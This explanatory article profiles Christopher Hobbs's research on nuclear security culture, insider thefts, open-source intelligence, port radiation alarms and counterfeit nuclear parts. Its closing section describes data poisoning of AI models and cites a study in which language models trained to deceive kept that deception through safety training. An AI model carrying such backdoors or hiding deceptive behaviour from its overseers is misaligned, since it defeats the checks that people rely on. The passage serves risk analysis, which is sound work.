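# Christopher Hobbs on nuclear security, new technology and the spread of CBRN weapons

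## Who is Christopher Hobbs, and why does his work centre on people?

Christopher Hobbs is Professor of Science and International Security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. He studies how governments and companies protect nuclear material, how officials catch smugglers, and how the means of making dangerous weapons spread from one country to another. He trained as a physicist, but most of his research is about the guards, engineers, managers and inspectors on whom technical systems depend. With Matthew Moran, a professor of international security at King's, he argues that nuclear security fails mainly because of how people perform, even at sites with good fences and sensors.

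Hobbs has a master's degree in physics from Oxford and a doctorate in physics from the University of London. He has worked at King's College London since February 2006. His staff profile, *Professor Christopher Hobbs*, lists him as a former co-director of the Centre for Science and Security Studies (CSSS) and a former director of the King's Institute for Applied Security Studies. He now directs the UK's Nuclear Security Capacity Building Programme, in which government, universities and industry work together to reduce nuclear security risks around the world. He has also published on data tools for border detectors and on counterfeit parts in the nuclear supply chain, nearly always with co-authors.

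Much of the work described below came out of CSSS, which brought scientists together with specialists in politics, international relations and history. Its present status is unclear. King's College London has since launched a Centre for Nuclear Strategy and Security, also in War Studies, but did not say in its announcement whether the new centre replaces CSSS. CSSS was still issuing papers in August 2024. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *King's College London*, an undated directory entry, describes it as active. Doha Forum's *Dr. Hassan Elbahtimy* lists Elbahtimy, a War Studies lecturer, as a past director, which would fit a merger, a closure or an ordinary change of director.

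### Four terms

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons, materials and threats, such as the chemical nerve agent sarin. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts involving nuclear material or facilities, for example by searching bags for stolen uranium. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents and limiting their harm, for example by installing a backup pump to keep a reactor cool. Non-proliferation covers efforts to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means to make them, such as a government's refusal to license the export of centrifuge parts.

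One event can belong under several of these headings, as when a security lapse at one plant leads to proliferation. In *Insider Threats*, a teaching handbook, Hobbs and Moran (2015) retell the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the uranium enrichment company URENCO. In October 1974 Khan spent sixteen days translating secret centrifuge designs at the company's Almelo plant. When colleagues saw him taking notes in Urdu, he told them he was writing a personal letter. He also took original documents home. A colleague reported him three times for keeping restricted papers there, but nobody opened an official investigation. Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975, used the designs in its weapons programme, and later supplied centrifuge technology to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

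### The claim about human performance

King's College London's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security*, prepared for the national assessment of university research, states the thesis in its strongest form. It attributes almost all nuclear sabotage and theft of nuclear material to poor human performance. A later King's College London feature article, *Strengthening global nuclear security* (2022), repeats the sentence. Neither text gives the number of incidents or the criteria for including them.

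Hobbs and Moran make the idea more precise with three case studies in *Exploring the human dimension of nuclear security* (2022), their main statement of the argument. The earliest is a 1979 theft at a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. David Learned Dale, a temporary contractor on the day shift, was not allowed on site at night. Hobbs and Moran write in the handbook that he got past the checkpoint by showing his Florida driving licence, which had the same blue background as a permanent employee's badge, as he had done several times before. He drove through a gap where workers had removed a gate for maintenance, parked beside the laboratory, and entered through a door that was ajar because its lock had failed. He left with two cans of low enriched uranium powder and tried to extort 100,000 dollars from the company. The plant had checkpoints, restricted parking, key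 cards and locks, and Dale got past all of them without any special skill.

Rodney Wilkinson rehearsed for an attack on Koeberg, a South African nuclear power station then under construction, by carrying bottles of spirits past the guards. One guard caught him and let him off with a warning. In December 1982 he brought in four limpet mines the same way, and the explosions delayed the station by eighteen months. The most recent of the three cases involved outsiders. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. Guards had grown used to false alarms, and some of the cameras were broken.

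This argument combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people with authorised access commit the worst thefts. The handbook states that every publicly known theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium involved an insider. The second is that careless practice lets intruders of any kind succeed, as happened at Y-12. The cases support this second claim well, because in each of them a working rule or device was in place and somebody failed to apply or maintain it. It is harder to tell from three chosen cases how often that happens. The claim could also become true by definition, because people design, buy, install and repair every lock, so a patient investigator can trace almost any failure to a person. The thesis is most informative as a prediction that, among sites with similar equipment, those with better habits will be harder to rob.

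### The interviews at UK nuclear sites

The field calls those habits security culture, meaning the shared beliefs and habits in an organisation that determine whether its security rules work in practice. Interest in it grew after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2008 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, published a guide to it. The guide is voluntary. States set their own security requirements, so practice can vary a good deal between countries and organisations, as Alvira (2022) points out in *Re-emphasizing the Human Factor in Nuclear Security*. Hobbs and Moran wanted to know what happens to such guidance at a working site.

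They carried out 43 interviews as part of a wider assessment that ran from July 2017 to April 2018. The sites belonged to organisations under the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's older nuclear facilities. The NDA also paid for the research. The sites included power stations, stores of low-level waste, and facilities holding the types of nuclear material that need the strictest physical protection. The interviewees included security officers, a finance officer, a personnel manager, a company director and a contractor.

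The framework came from management studies, where scholars use "organisational culture" to mean what members of an organisation have learned to take for granted. Edgar Schein, whose work Hobbs and Moran draw on, divided culture into three layers. The first consists of things a visitor can see, such as badges and posters. The second consists of the values an organisation professes in its policies. The third and deepest consists of assumptions that staff rarely put into words, for instance that a colleague of twenty years could not be a thief. A site can score well on the first two layers and still be vulnerable because of the third. This is a good reason to interview people at length, since a questionnaire mostly collects the professed values.

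King's College London summarises the results as three common problems: an established environment of secrecy, a gap between perceived and real threats that varied by occupation, and leadership practices that unintentionally caused security problems. Technical, operational and managerial staff had a much more abstract idea of the threat than security staff did, and Alvira notes that the difference was greatest for insider threats. Secrecy is a plausible explanation, because if only the security department hears about incidents, other staff have to imagine the threat, and rules against an imaginary threat are easy to resent or skip. Hobbs and Moran cite an older study for the US nuclear regulator, which found that most insider thefts happened more than five years after the thief started work. Staff who expect an insider to be a suspicious newcomer would therefore overlook the longer-serving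 colleagues who committed most of these thefts.

Hobbs and Moran criticise rigid, top-down management and urge managers to ask employees at every level for ideas when writing new procedures. They expect this to produce cheaper solutions and involve people outside the security department. They also recommend sharing more information about real incidents and tying security culture more closely to the older, better established work on safety culture. The last recommendation is awkward because safety culture depends on staff talking openly about mistakes, while security departments have reasons to keep weaknesses quiet. Interviewees at some organisations said that security staff had become more approachable and more willing to discuss procedures in detail.

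Forty-three interviews are enough to show that such gaps exist and to suggest why. But they come from one country, and every interview the article cites individually took place in Cumbria, the county of the Sellafield nuclear site. The NDA's head of security helped arrange the interviews, which may have made some people careful about what they said. The study identifies likely weaknesses but does not estimate how much each one matters. It also did not compare culture with results, for example by checking whether sites with a narrower gap in threat perception did better in security tests.

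King's research assessment document dates the article to 2020, in volume 27 of *The Nonproliferation Review*, but Hobbs's profile gives June 2022 and volume 28. The journal's record supports the profile. The article is in volume 28, nominally dated 2021, and went online on 9 June 2022. The NDA had received the initial findings in a restricted report in April 2018, so the industry was acting on the research four years before outside scholars could read the article.

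### Inspectors and hosts in Norway

Hobbs found a similar human influence in the verification of nuclear disarmament, which looks far more technical. If a state agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, foreign inspectors would have to use measurements and seals to confirm that it had done so, without learning how the weapons work. From 2014 to 2017 Hobbs, Moran and their King's colleagues Wyn Bowen and Hassan Elbahtimy studied a simulation of this process at a working nuclear facility in Norway, with funding from the British and Norwegian governments. They looked at whether personal relations between the inspectors and their hosts affected the technical assessments.

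The relations did have an effect, according to King's College London, and the finding challenged the usual view of dismantlement as an objective, technical procedure. If trust between the two teams shapes what inspectors conclude, a host can cultivate that trust to get a favourable verdict. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains the country's warheads, said afterwards that it had adjusted its work to consider human factors at every stage of disarmament. Because participants in a simulation know that no real warhead is at stake, the exercise is better evidence that the effect can occur than of its size in a real inspection.

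### How an insider works

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access or knowledge causes harm, deliberately or not. The 2015 handbook deals only with deliberate threats, and its opening case shows why these insiders are hard to stop.

Leonid Smirnov was an engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a state research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. He weighed highly enriched uranium, kept account of it, and handed it out to research teams. The material was 90 percent uranium-235, which is weapons grade. In 1992, inflation was rapidly reducing the value of his wages, and he read in a newspaper about an insider at another facility who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium. He decided to take the same amount.

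In Hobbs and Moran's reconstruction, he waited until he was alone, filled a small glass vial of the kind the laboratory used for samples, and sealed and wiped it. He checked it for contamination with a Geiger counter, wrapped it in paper, put it in his bag and walked out at the end of his shift. At home he emptied it into a jar on his balcony. He did this some 25 to 30 times in three and a half months, with up to 60 grams in each vial, and ended up with about 1.5 kilograms.

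The institute kept accounts of its uranium, but the laboratory tolerated an "irretrievable loss" of around 3 percent because some material always sticks to equipment or leaves with the waste. Smirnov processed the uranium carefully enough to take about 1 percent a month and stay below that limit, so the books never showed a theft. Police caught him by accident. He met three neighbours at Podolsk railway station, and police who suspected them of stealing batteries arrested all four. He had not found a buyer, and a court gave him three years' probation.

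Smirnov had the advantages the IAEA uses to classify insiders, which are access, authority and knowledge. He could be alone with the material, he controlled the weighing, and he knew how much could go missing before anyone asked. An outsider would have needed to defeat several barriers to gain any one of these advantages. Yet the case supports the thesis about human performance less well than Wilmington does, because Luch had no radiation monitors at its exits and, it seems, no rule that two people must be present when anyone handles the uranium. A detector at the gate might well have stopped him on the first evening. He was caught because of some stolen batteries, which also shows a weakness in the evidence on insiders generally, since it covers only the cases that were discovered.

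Operators who want to guard against insiders like Smirnov can find plenty of published advice. Stewart and Hobbs (2025) studied that advice in *Systematic analysis of security advice on the topic of insider threats*, published in *Computers & Security*. Robert Kennedy, a criminologist at the University of Portsmouth, cites their paper in *Managing insider risk 'entities' as the route to security convergence* for the view that existing methods of managing insider risk are limited and lack transparency. He sets it beside a similar complaint from other scholars, that personnel security often rests on custom with little evidence behind it. If they are right, a manager working through a standard checklist cannot easily tell which items come from real incidents and which were copied from older checklists. Kennedy summarises the paper only briefly and does not say which kinds of advice are weakest.

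The problem is growing on the digital side, where the insider may be a program. Kennedy, who interviewed fourteen British security practitioners, argues that definitions limited to humans are out of date, and cites other researchers who say any code with the power to make decisions could be an insider risk. An AI agent with a login has access, some authority and a good deal of knowledge, much as Smirnov did. It has no wages to lose and no career history to vet, so advice about debts and grievances will not help much, but limits on access and a second person's approval still apply. Kennedy extends the term to software, whereas insiders in the 2015 handbook are individuals with malicious intent.

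### Training, and whether it works

Hobbs has spent much of his career turning these findings into courses. From 2014 to 2022 he led the UK's Nuclear Security Culture Programme, which ran training, workshops and culture assessments abroad with a multi-million-pound government grant. He now directs the Capacity Building Programme, which continues this work. He has also chaired the International Nuclear Security Education Network, through which universities share teaching on the subject.

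The handbooks supply the classroom material. Because nuclear incidents are rare, Hobbs and Moran added five cases from other industries, including a bank, a casino and a diamond mine, to their five nuclear ones. A teacher can tell a case from start to finish and ask students to criticise the security, or pause at each barrier the insider meets and ask how likely detection is there before revealing what happened. The second method makes an abstract idea like security culture easier to grasp, since students have to decide whether a bored guard at a gate at 10.50 on a Friday night would look closely at a blue card. *Security Culture* (Chapman, Downes and colleagues, 2017), a later handbook with Hobbs and Moran among its eight authors, applies the same approach to whole organisations.

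There is little evidence that this work has made nuclear material safer from theft. The fullest account is the research assessment document, which King's wrote about itself for an exercise that influences university funding. It lists more than thirty activities and work with practitioners in over twenty countries. In its testimonials, the head of Nigeria's nuclear regulator wrote that the training had "in no small measure enhanced the regulatory practices" of his organisation. A British official, whose department had paid for the programme, wrote that many participating organisations had gone on to strengthen their policies. The NDA's testimonial came from Paul Tonks, the head of security who had helped to set up the interviews.

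These witnesses were close to the work and may well be right, but they mostly describe changed policy and satisfied participants. The NDA passed the restricted report to the 14 companies and subsidiaries in its estate, and King's College London credits it with new policies and training there. The published version omits the details without explanation, possibly for security reasons. Counting thefts would not show whether security had improved either, because thefts are so rare that a site with poor security can go for decades without one.

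Hobbs has acknowledged part of the gap. In *Nuclear Security Culture*, Hobbs, Salisbury and colleagues (2021) observed that very few studies had examined why effective culture programmes are hard to establish in industry, or how to overcome the difficulties. An operator could use better measures, such as sending testers with false badges to the gate before and after a course, or counting how often staff report a door left open. The NDA has adopted the interview method for its future assessments, and a second round at the same sites could at least show whether finance officers' and engineers' views of the insider threat have moved closer to those of their security colleagues.

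## What can data tools add to the search for smuggled material and hidden weapons programmes?

Good security at a site makes theft harder, but Leonid Smirnov carried uranium home for more than three months before anyone noticed, and a government that wants a bomb can build its own plants in secret. Outsiders then have to find the stolen material or the secret programme. Hobbs has studied two sources they can use, public information and the radiation detectors at ports. Both produce more data than people can examine, and real cases are so rare that analysts have few examples to learn from.

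### Public information about secret programmes

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is drawn from publicly available information, such as trade records, scientific papers and social media videos. Hobbs, Moran and Salisbury (2014), who edited *Open Source Intelligence in the Twenty-First Century*, argued in the book that the internet had transformed the supply of such information and moved OSINT from the edge of intelligence work to its core. Daniel Salisbury was then researching export controls at King's. The book's nine chapters cover methods first, then nuclear proliferation, humanitarian crises and terrorism.

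The editors open with the chemical weapons attack near Damascus on 21 August 2013. When the White House blamed the Syrian government, it cited videos, witness accounts and thousands of social media reports from at least twelve places in the area. This material clearly showed the aftermath of a chemical attack, but the editors asked whether it could also establish who was responsible, since parts of the opposition had reason to encourage a Western intervention and commentators doubted that anyone could verify the videos. They added that governments had their own motive for stressing open sources, because the 2003 invasion of Iraq had made secret intelligence a sensitive subject.

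Capability and intention are just as hard to separate in nuclear matters. Hobbs and Moran's own chapter, "Armchair Safeguards", examines how the IAEA can use public information to assess both. Scientific papers give clues to what a country's engineers can do. Its plans are harder to judge, because weapons programmes are secret, political statements may be false, and much of the technology is dual-use, with both civil and military purposes. An enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or, if it runs the uranium through more stages, material for a bomb. An analyst reading a series of papers on centrifuges would therefore learn more about a country's skills than about its plans.

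Salisbury's chapter deals with purchasing. States such as Iran and North Korea cannot make all the technology they need in sufficient quantity and quality, so they try to buy it abroad, and their attempts leave traces with suppliers. He considered companies' own information a largely untapped source and thought public accounts of past attempts could help warn companies about future ones.

Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi (2025), in *The rise of open-source intelligence*, see OSINT as an evolution of traditional practice rather than a revolution, as agencies have always collected and processed large amounts of information. The 2014 book offers some support for this view, as its editors mention that senior US intelligence figures had claimed for many years that open sources could meet more than 80 percent of their needs. On this view, the new data has changed the scale of the work, but analysts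 still need skill in judging which sources to believe.

### Dividing the work between analysts and software

In *Fusing algorithms and analysts* (2018), Hobbs, Christopher Eldridge and Moran addressed the problem of scale. They thought automation was necessary, because software had greatly expanded what analysts could gather, filter and link. But they opposed attempts to replace people at every stage from collection to final analysis, which they expected would limit what OSINT could do. They drew on cognitive engineering, which designs systems around how people think and work, and proposed that people and software should each do what they do best and make up for the other's weaknesses. The article offers a principle for designing systems but does not measure how well any system performs.

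The Damascus videos illustrate why complete automation looked unwise. A program could collect them and sort them by time and place, but an analyst also had to find out who had filmed a video and what that person stood to gain before deciding whether to believe it.

In an exploratory study, *Role of Automated Open Source Systems in the Intelligence Analysis*, Thomas, Damera and Haselkorn asked one senior political analyst to think aloud while he used a commercial, partly automated system to assess the stability of northern Niger's uranium-mining region. He began with a mental model of the situation, added facts to it, looked for relationships among them and then made his judgement. The system was not well suited to this way of working, but the researchers concluded that a better design could help ensure that experts consider important lines of inquiry. One expert is weak evidence, but the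 result suggests that software could help analysts check their own assumptions, a use that discussions of "big data" usually leave out.

Language models can now do much of the reading and summarising that analysts did in 2018. Practitioners who spoke to OpenCanada worried about unreliable output and about colleagues who rely on the models too heavily. One of them asked the "deep research" function of Google's Gemini to investigate its own user. It found the analyst's OSINT work and an old page from an acting career, but made a mistake about the analyst's identity. This is a single anecdote about one version of a fast-changing product, so it is not evidence of today's error rates. OpenCanada also argues that analysts urgently need AI because the volume of material, much of it now AI-generated, is becoming too large for people to handle.

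People have become less reliable judges of credibility. Analysts often verify a video by matching its landmarks to maps and satellite images. According to the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*, generative tools make it ever easier to add or remove people and objects in genuine footage, and a recognisable landmark can then make the altered version more convincing. Entirely artificial videos that also matched a real location were not yet a widespread threat when the article appeared, but it predicted that this would soon change. A person watching such a video has no obvious advantage over a program, and both need evidence from outside the picture, such as the original file or footage from a second camera.

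The 2018 principle of combining strengths has therefore held up better than any fixed list of human tasks. Dividing the work by how easily someone can check an answer and how much harm a mistake could do now makes more sense. An analyst can check an AI agent's report of a new tunnel at a nuclear site by looking at the satellite image, but nobody can quickly check a finding that a government has decided to build a bomb, and a wrong answer could contribute to a war.

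Checking also requires people who know the subject. The Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* describes open-source nuclear analysis as "as much art as science" and estimates that a newcomer can take years to become highly competent. If agents take over the routine searches that beginners learn from, there may be fewer experts just as the need for them grows. Fischer (2026), in *Too much information, too little IAEA*, cites an IAEA estimate that world nuclear power capacity will increase by a factor of 2.5, and more countries with nuclear programmes will mean more sites and data to watch.

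### Why harmless cargo sets off alarms

At a closed Senate hearing in 1946, someone asked the physicist Robert Oppenheimer how to detect an atomic bomb on its way into New York. "With a screwdriver," he replied, meaning that inspectors would have to open every crate. *Combating nuclear smuggling* (Downes, Hobbs and Salisbury, 2019) retells the story and describes the secret study that followed in the 1950s. The study concluded that detectors would work only at fairly short range and that shielding could defeat passive detectors, which measure only the radiation that reaches them.

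Ports use radiation portal monitors, which are fixed detectors that scan vehicles or containers for radiation as they pass. In *Data Science in Support of Radiation Detection for Border Monitoring*, Hobbs, McBurney and Oliver (2020) explain how these monitors work. The monitor counts neutrons and gamma rays while a lorry drives slowly through. Neutrons, which are rare in most places, trigger an alarm automatically. Many ordinary things emit gamma rays, so the operator sets a threshold and the alarm sounds only above it. The monitor also records how the gamma count varies along the container, and an official checks this profile for oddities such as a sharp spike, which might indicate a strong, concentrated source.

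Granite, ceramics, fertiliser, bananas and cat litter can all set off a radiation monitor. Bananas and some fertilisers contain potassium, a tiny part of which is radioactive. Standard monitors measure gamma-ray energy too crudely to identify the source. After an alarm, officers therefore compare the reading with the shipment's declared contents and may send the container for a second inspection with handheld instruments, which can take tens of minutes. If the source is still unclear, they unpack the container, which can take hours.

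Suppose that one million containers pass through a port, one holds stolen uranium, and 1 percent of the innocent ones set off an alarm. Officers then have about 10,000 alarms to clear. Even if the monitor detects the uranium, any given alarm has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the real one. Second inspections, at twenty minutes each, would take more than 3,300 hours. An officer who has cleared thousands of loads of tiles will expect the next alarm to be tiles too, much as the guards at Y-12 had grown used to false alarms.

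The assumed rate is realistic. Hobbs and his co-authors cite a US Department of Energy estimate that natural radioactivity sets off alarms for 1.66 percent of containers at seaports. They calculate that this would produce about 1,800 alarms a day at Shanghai, the world's busiest port. The true figure is probably lower, because they count each twenty-foot unit as one container, and a forty-foot container counts as two units.

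Operators can reduce the burden by raising the alarm threshold. But highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation, and even less gets through shielding, so a higher threshold makes the most dangerous cargo more likely to pass without an alarm.

### What ports do about the alarms

Governments spent heavily on these systems before anyone had studied closely how officers used them. The United States alone spent $850 million from 2003 to 2011 on its Megaports Initiative, which installed detectors at foreign ports. Downes, Hobbs and Salisbury sent an anonymous survey to people familiar with operations at maritime facilities, and interviewed academics, regulators, shipping companies, trade associations and international organisations. They withheld the names of countries and ports so that smugglers could not use the results.

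Innocent alarms made up less than 1 percent of scans at some facilities and more than 10 percent at others. The share of alarms sent for a second inspection ranged from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. A very low share could mean that skilled officers resolve most alarms from the profile and the paperwork, or that they let containers through without proper checks. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, but King's College London reports that safety and commercial concerns often outweighed security. Downes, Hobbs and Salisbury call the system fragmented, and recommend international standards, more sharing of good practice and better tools for assessing alarms.

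Customs services pick out containers suspected of carrying drugs in advance, but they cannot easily do the same for nuclear material. Their targeting software relies on past seizures, and there have been too few nuclear cases to reveal a pattern. This shortage of cases also limits numerical models of terrorism. A drug smuggler can accept losing some shipments, but someone with a single stolen batch of uranium would probably behave differently. Port detectors are only one way to catch a smuggler, and before 2001 most seizures of nuclear material came from police investigations.

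The researchers presented an early version of the work to a closed government audience in November 2015. Its recommendations on innocent alarms and assessment tools went into a British and American guide for the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit.

### Sorting alarms by their shape

Hobbs then tried to build such a tool with Peter McBurney and Dominic Oliver of King's informatics department. They reasoned that a load of fertiliser should produce a different gamma profile from a load of bathroom tiles. If software could recognise the usual profiles, officers could clear many alarms at the first scan without new detectors.

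The IAEA supplied records from ports in three countries. The team removed those with missing product codes, wrong weights or obvious errors, leaving 720 of more than 1,000 alarms. (King's College London's account of the project mentions "thousands" of alarm records, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.) The team subtracted the background radiation from each profile and divided the result by the cargo's weight. It compared only alarms from the same traffic lane, since weather, nearby lorries and the detectors themselves affect the readings.

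Speed was the main obstacle. Containers spent between 5.2 and 33.8 seconds in the monitor, which takes a reading every 0.2 seconds, so the same cargo could produce a short, squeezed profile or a long, stretched one. The researchers corrected for this with dynamic time warping, a technique that engineers also use to recognise words spoken at different speeds. It pairs the readings of two profiles in order, from the first pair to the last, and lets one reading match several in the other profile. Among all the permitted pairings it looks for the one with the smallest differences. If $a$ and $b$ are the readings and the best pairing has $T$ pairs, the dissimilarity of the two containers is the average difference per pair:

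$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|a_{i_t}-b_{j_t}\right|$$

A lorry with readings of 1, 3, 1 and a slower one with 1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 1 would have a dissimilarity of zero.

In a first trial with five alarms, three loads of fertiliser differed from one another by 0.32 to 0.55, and from a load of ceramics and a load of clay by 1.23 to 1.50. The team then applied clustering to all 153 alarms from the busiest lane. This method starts with every alarm in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Glazed ceramics, bathroom ceramics and fertiliser each tended to group together under all three of the common merging rules the team used. The grouping was imperfect, and the researchers showed it in diagrams without calculating an error rate.

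At a port, officers would compare a new alarm with a large library of known profiles. If a container declared as bathroom ceramics resembled fertiliser, they would inspect it again. If the container matched its declaration, an official would decide whether the match was close enough to release it.

This would be a good way to catch a false declaration, but a careful smuggler could declare the cargo truthfully and hide a little shielded uranium among real ceramics. The profile might still look like ceramics, and the match would encourage the officer to release the container. The researchers could not measure this danger because every alarm in their data came from naturally radioactive goods. They hoped to keep small differences visible by using the "Manhattan" distance to measure the gap between readings, but with one gamma count at each moment, this gives the same number as ordinary straight-line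 distance, so it adds no sensitivity. They acknowledged that smugglers have virtually unlimited options, and suggested testing how different amounts of threat material would change the clusters.

In the example of the million containers, a tool that cleared 90 percent of innocent alarms would leave officers with about 1,000 to investigate. That would help greatly, but it would be a disaster if the tool also cleared the uranium. Uranium that triggered no alarm would never reach the tool. Hobbs and his co-authors respond that ports with fewer alarms to investigate could lower their alarm thresholds and so detect weaker sources. That is possible, but the 2019 findings suggest that some ports would use the time saved to move cargo faster.

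To address the missing threats directly, researchers at the University of Michigan trained algorithms on laboratory measurements to pick out the signatures of bomb materials mixed with harmless sources, as the university's *Catching nuclear smugglers* describes. Their approach requires detectors that record more detail than a standard portal monitor, whereas the King's method works with equipment that ports already own.

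The King's study was part of an IAEA project that ran from December 2015 to November 2020. Charles Massey, who led the agency's detection technology team, wrote in December 2019 that the study was the first to explore how data science could support the assessment of alarms, and that it had "the potential to revolutionise" detection at ports. His agency had paid for the work, and his claim that it was the first is too strong, since *The use of artificial neural networks in PVT-based radiation portal monitors* (2008) had already addressed innocent alarms. King's College London's account names no port that had adopted the method, and it is unclear whether any has since. Some groundwork for a library of profiles exists, as Thai Customs joined the project in July 2018 and, according to the IAEA, collected records that link alarms to the declared goods and to what officers found in second inspections.

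## How could AI help or harm the nuclear supply chain?

Counterfeit items enter nuclear plants through suppliers. They are parts, materials, software or documents that someone passes off as genuine, such as a steel pipe with a forged test certificate. Industry guidance uses the broader term "counterfeit, fraudulent and suspect items" (CFSI).

*Counterfeiting, Artificial Intelligence, and Supply Chains in the Nuclear Sector* (Hobbs and Naser, 2025) is Hobbs's fullest published treatment of AI. He wrote it with Zoha Naser, a research assistant at King's, and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) published it in April 2025. Hobbs and Naser argue that AI can help plants find counterfeits but also gives counterfeiters new ways into the supply chain. The nuclear industry seemed to have made little use of AI in managing its supply chains, so they rely mostly on examples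 from other industries and on reasoning about what could happen.

### How counterfeits get into a plant

Steel pipe for hot steam needs heat treatment to make it less likely to crack. A dishonest supplier can skip the treatment and sell the pipe with a false certificate. According to Hobbs and Naser, counterfeit steel pipes carrying steam ruptured at a nuclear facility in China in 2006 and killed two workers. They do not name the plant, and their only source is a guide for suppliers to Hinkley Point C, a British nuclear power station under construction.

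*Securing the Nuclear Supply Chain* (Hobbs, Naser and colleagues, 2024), an IAEA-funded handbook, describes better documented cases. In January 2007 a Canadian plant bought 50 operational amplifiers, small components that strengthen weak electrical signals, and all 50 were counterfeit. The plant's supplier had bought them from a vendor, who had bought them from an unauthorised distributor. Workers installed five of them in 2008. That September, during a test the plant ran every three weeks, a device that helps shut down the reactor tripped at 121.8 percent instead of its normal 119.5 percent. It took about another month to trace the fault to a counterfeit amplifier.

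Bad parts can also get into a plant when work is rushed. In 2012 the Laguna Verde plant in Mexico needed an urgent repair to an emergency diesel generator, which powers the cooling systems if other supplies fail. The generator caught fire shortly after a contractor finished the work. Investigators found bearings with the right part number but a slightly different design, and concluded that their silver coating had probably worn away and blocked the lubrication. They could not tell where in the supply chain the faulty coating came from, or whether the bearings were counterfeit or just substandard.

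In South Korea the main problem was false paperwork. From 2003 to 2012, eight suppliers sold the operator Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power 7,682 items with fraudulent quality certificates. Most were ordinary fuses, diodes and relays. An anonymous tip-off exposed the fraud. In 2013 the authorities found false certificates for control cables, which matter far more in an accident. Only one of six cable samples had passed its first tests, and managers at the operator then allegedly helped the supplier and a testing firm falsify the results.

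The motive in such cases is usually money, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that most publicly known cases concern safety. They largely infer the risk to nuclear security, reasoning that an attacker could plant a counterfeit part on purpose or exploit a weakness that a greedy supplier had created by accident. They cite counterfeit Cisco network devices that the Finnish company F-Secure examined in 2020. The devices got past authenticity checks, but F-Secure found no backdoor for spying. A clear example of deliberate sabotage comes from outside the nuclear industry. In September 2024, exploding pagers and walkie-talkies killed more than 30 people in Lebanon.

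### How common are they?

Nobody has a reliable count of counterfeit parts in nuclear plants. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, reported that at least 72 of the country's 113 operating nuclear plants had, or were suspected of having, counterfeit or non-conforming parts. Hobbs and Naser cite this as more than 60 percent. The figure is now 36 years old, and it combines counterfeits, which are meant to deceive, with parts that fail to meet their specification, perhaps through an honest mistake. The share of plants with actual counterfeits may have been much lower.

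In their own more recent survey, from September 2024, over 40 percent of respondents from the nuclear industry said their organisations had experienced attempts to bring in counterfeits. The paper does not give the number of respondents, their countries or how the researchers found them. Some may work for the same company and be reporting the same incident, and people who have dealt with a counterfeit are probably more willing to answer questions about it. The result also includes failed attempts. It shows that the problem is familiar in the industry, but not how many plants have counterfeits installed.

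King's researchers also ran a survey for an IAEA project on counterfeit items. World Nuclear News' *IAEA project considers implications of counterfeit and fraudulent items* describes it as an anonymous survey of nuclear professionals closing on 30 April, so it may be a different one.

Hobbs and Naser think that people have "arguably underestimated" the risk from counterfeit parts. A 2022 inquiry by the inspector general of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives this view some support. The inquiry followed an allegation that "most, if not all" US plants contained such parts, as IFLScience's *Many US Nuclear Plants Contain Counterfeit Parts, Finds Official Report* recounts. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the inquiry found that many reported cases had received too little investigation, and that plants in different regions did not tell one another about them.

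Companies also have reasons not to share information. The IAEA's *Tackling Counterfeit Items in the Nuclear Supply Chain* reports that the agency's project, which brought together researchers from 11 countries in 2023 and 2024, identified confidentiality, fear of lawsuits and national security rules as the main obstacles to sharing it across borders.

However, the trade publication SecuringIndustry reported that the NRC regarded reports of counterfeits entering the supply chain as uncommon. The King's handbook suggests why counterfeits might be rare: parts made specifically for nuclear plants are hard to copy and have a small market, so counterfeiting goods such as handbags is an easier way to make money. The Korean fuses and relays suggest that the weak point is probably ordinary components, which plants buy from the same suppliers as everyone else. Reports could be uncommon because counterfeits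 are rare or because they are well hidden. A tip-off, a failed test and a fire exposed three of the cases above, which suggests that routine checks on delivery miss many counterfeits.

### The risks of using AI to choose suppliers and parts

If a plant uses an AI model to judge which suppliers it can trust, an attacker could corrupt the model's training data so that it gives wrong or manipulated outputs. This is called data poisoning. In 2019 Tianyu Gu and colleagues at New York University poisoned training data so that driving software would read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A poisoned supplier model might similarly rate a counterfeiter as safe. An insider who knows how the model works would have the best chance of success.

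Hobbs and Naser warn that poisoning as little as 0.1 percent of the training data can significantly change a model's decisions. They took this figure from a blog post by ReversingLabs, a software security company, and no single percentage can hold for every model and kind of attack. The warning is still useful for small datasets, since 0.1 percent of a file of 50,000 supplier records is only 50 records.

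A model can also learn errors from its training data without any attack. Until 2012 the Korean operator's files presumably listed thousands of falsely certified parts as good. A model trained on those files would have learned to classify the eight suppliers responsible as reliable. A plant also cannot assume that further training will repair a bad model. Hobbs and Naser cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively, and the deception survived later safety training.

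The paper is less reliable on when a model is open to poisoning. It describes AI as "constantly learning and growing", but developers release most models as fixed versions, which change only when someone updates or retrains them. The definition in the EU's AI Act is more careful, stating only that AI systems "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Case Lackner and Zarka (2025) quote it in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, a companion report from the VCDNP.

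A plant can test a fixed version of a model thoroughly, refuse automatic updates, and repeat the tests before accepting a new version. It would still have to protect any database the model uses while running, since false entries could cause errors even if the model itself never changes.

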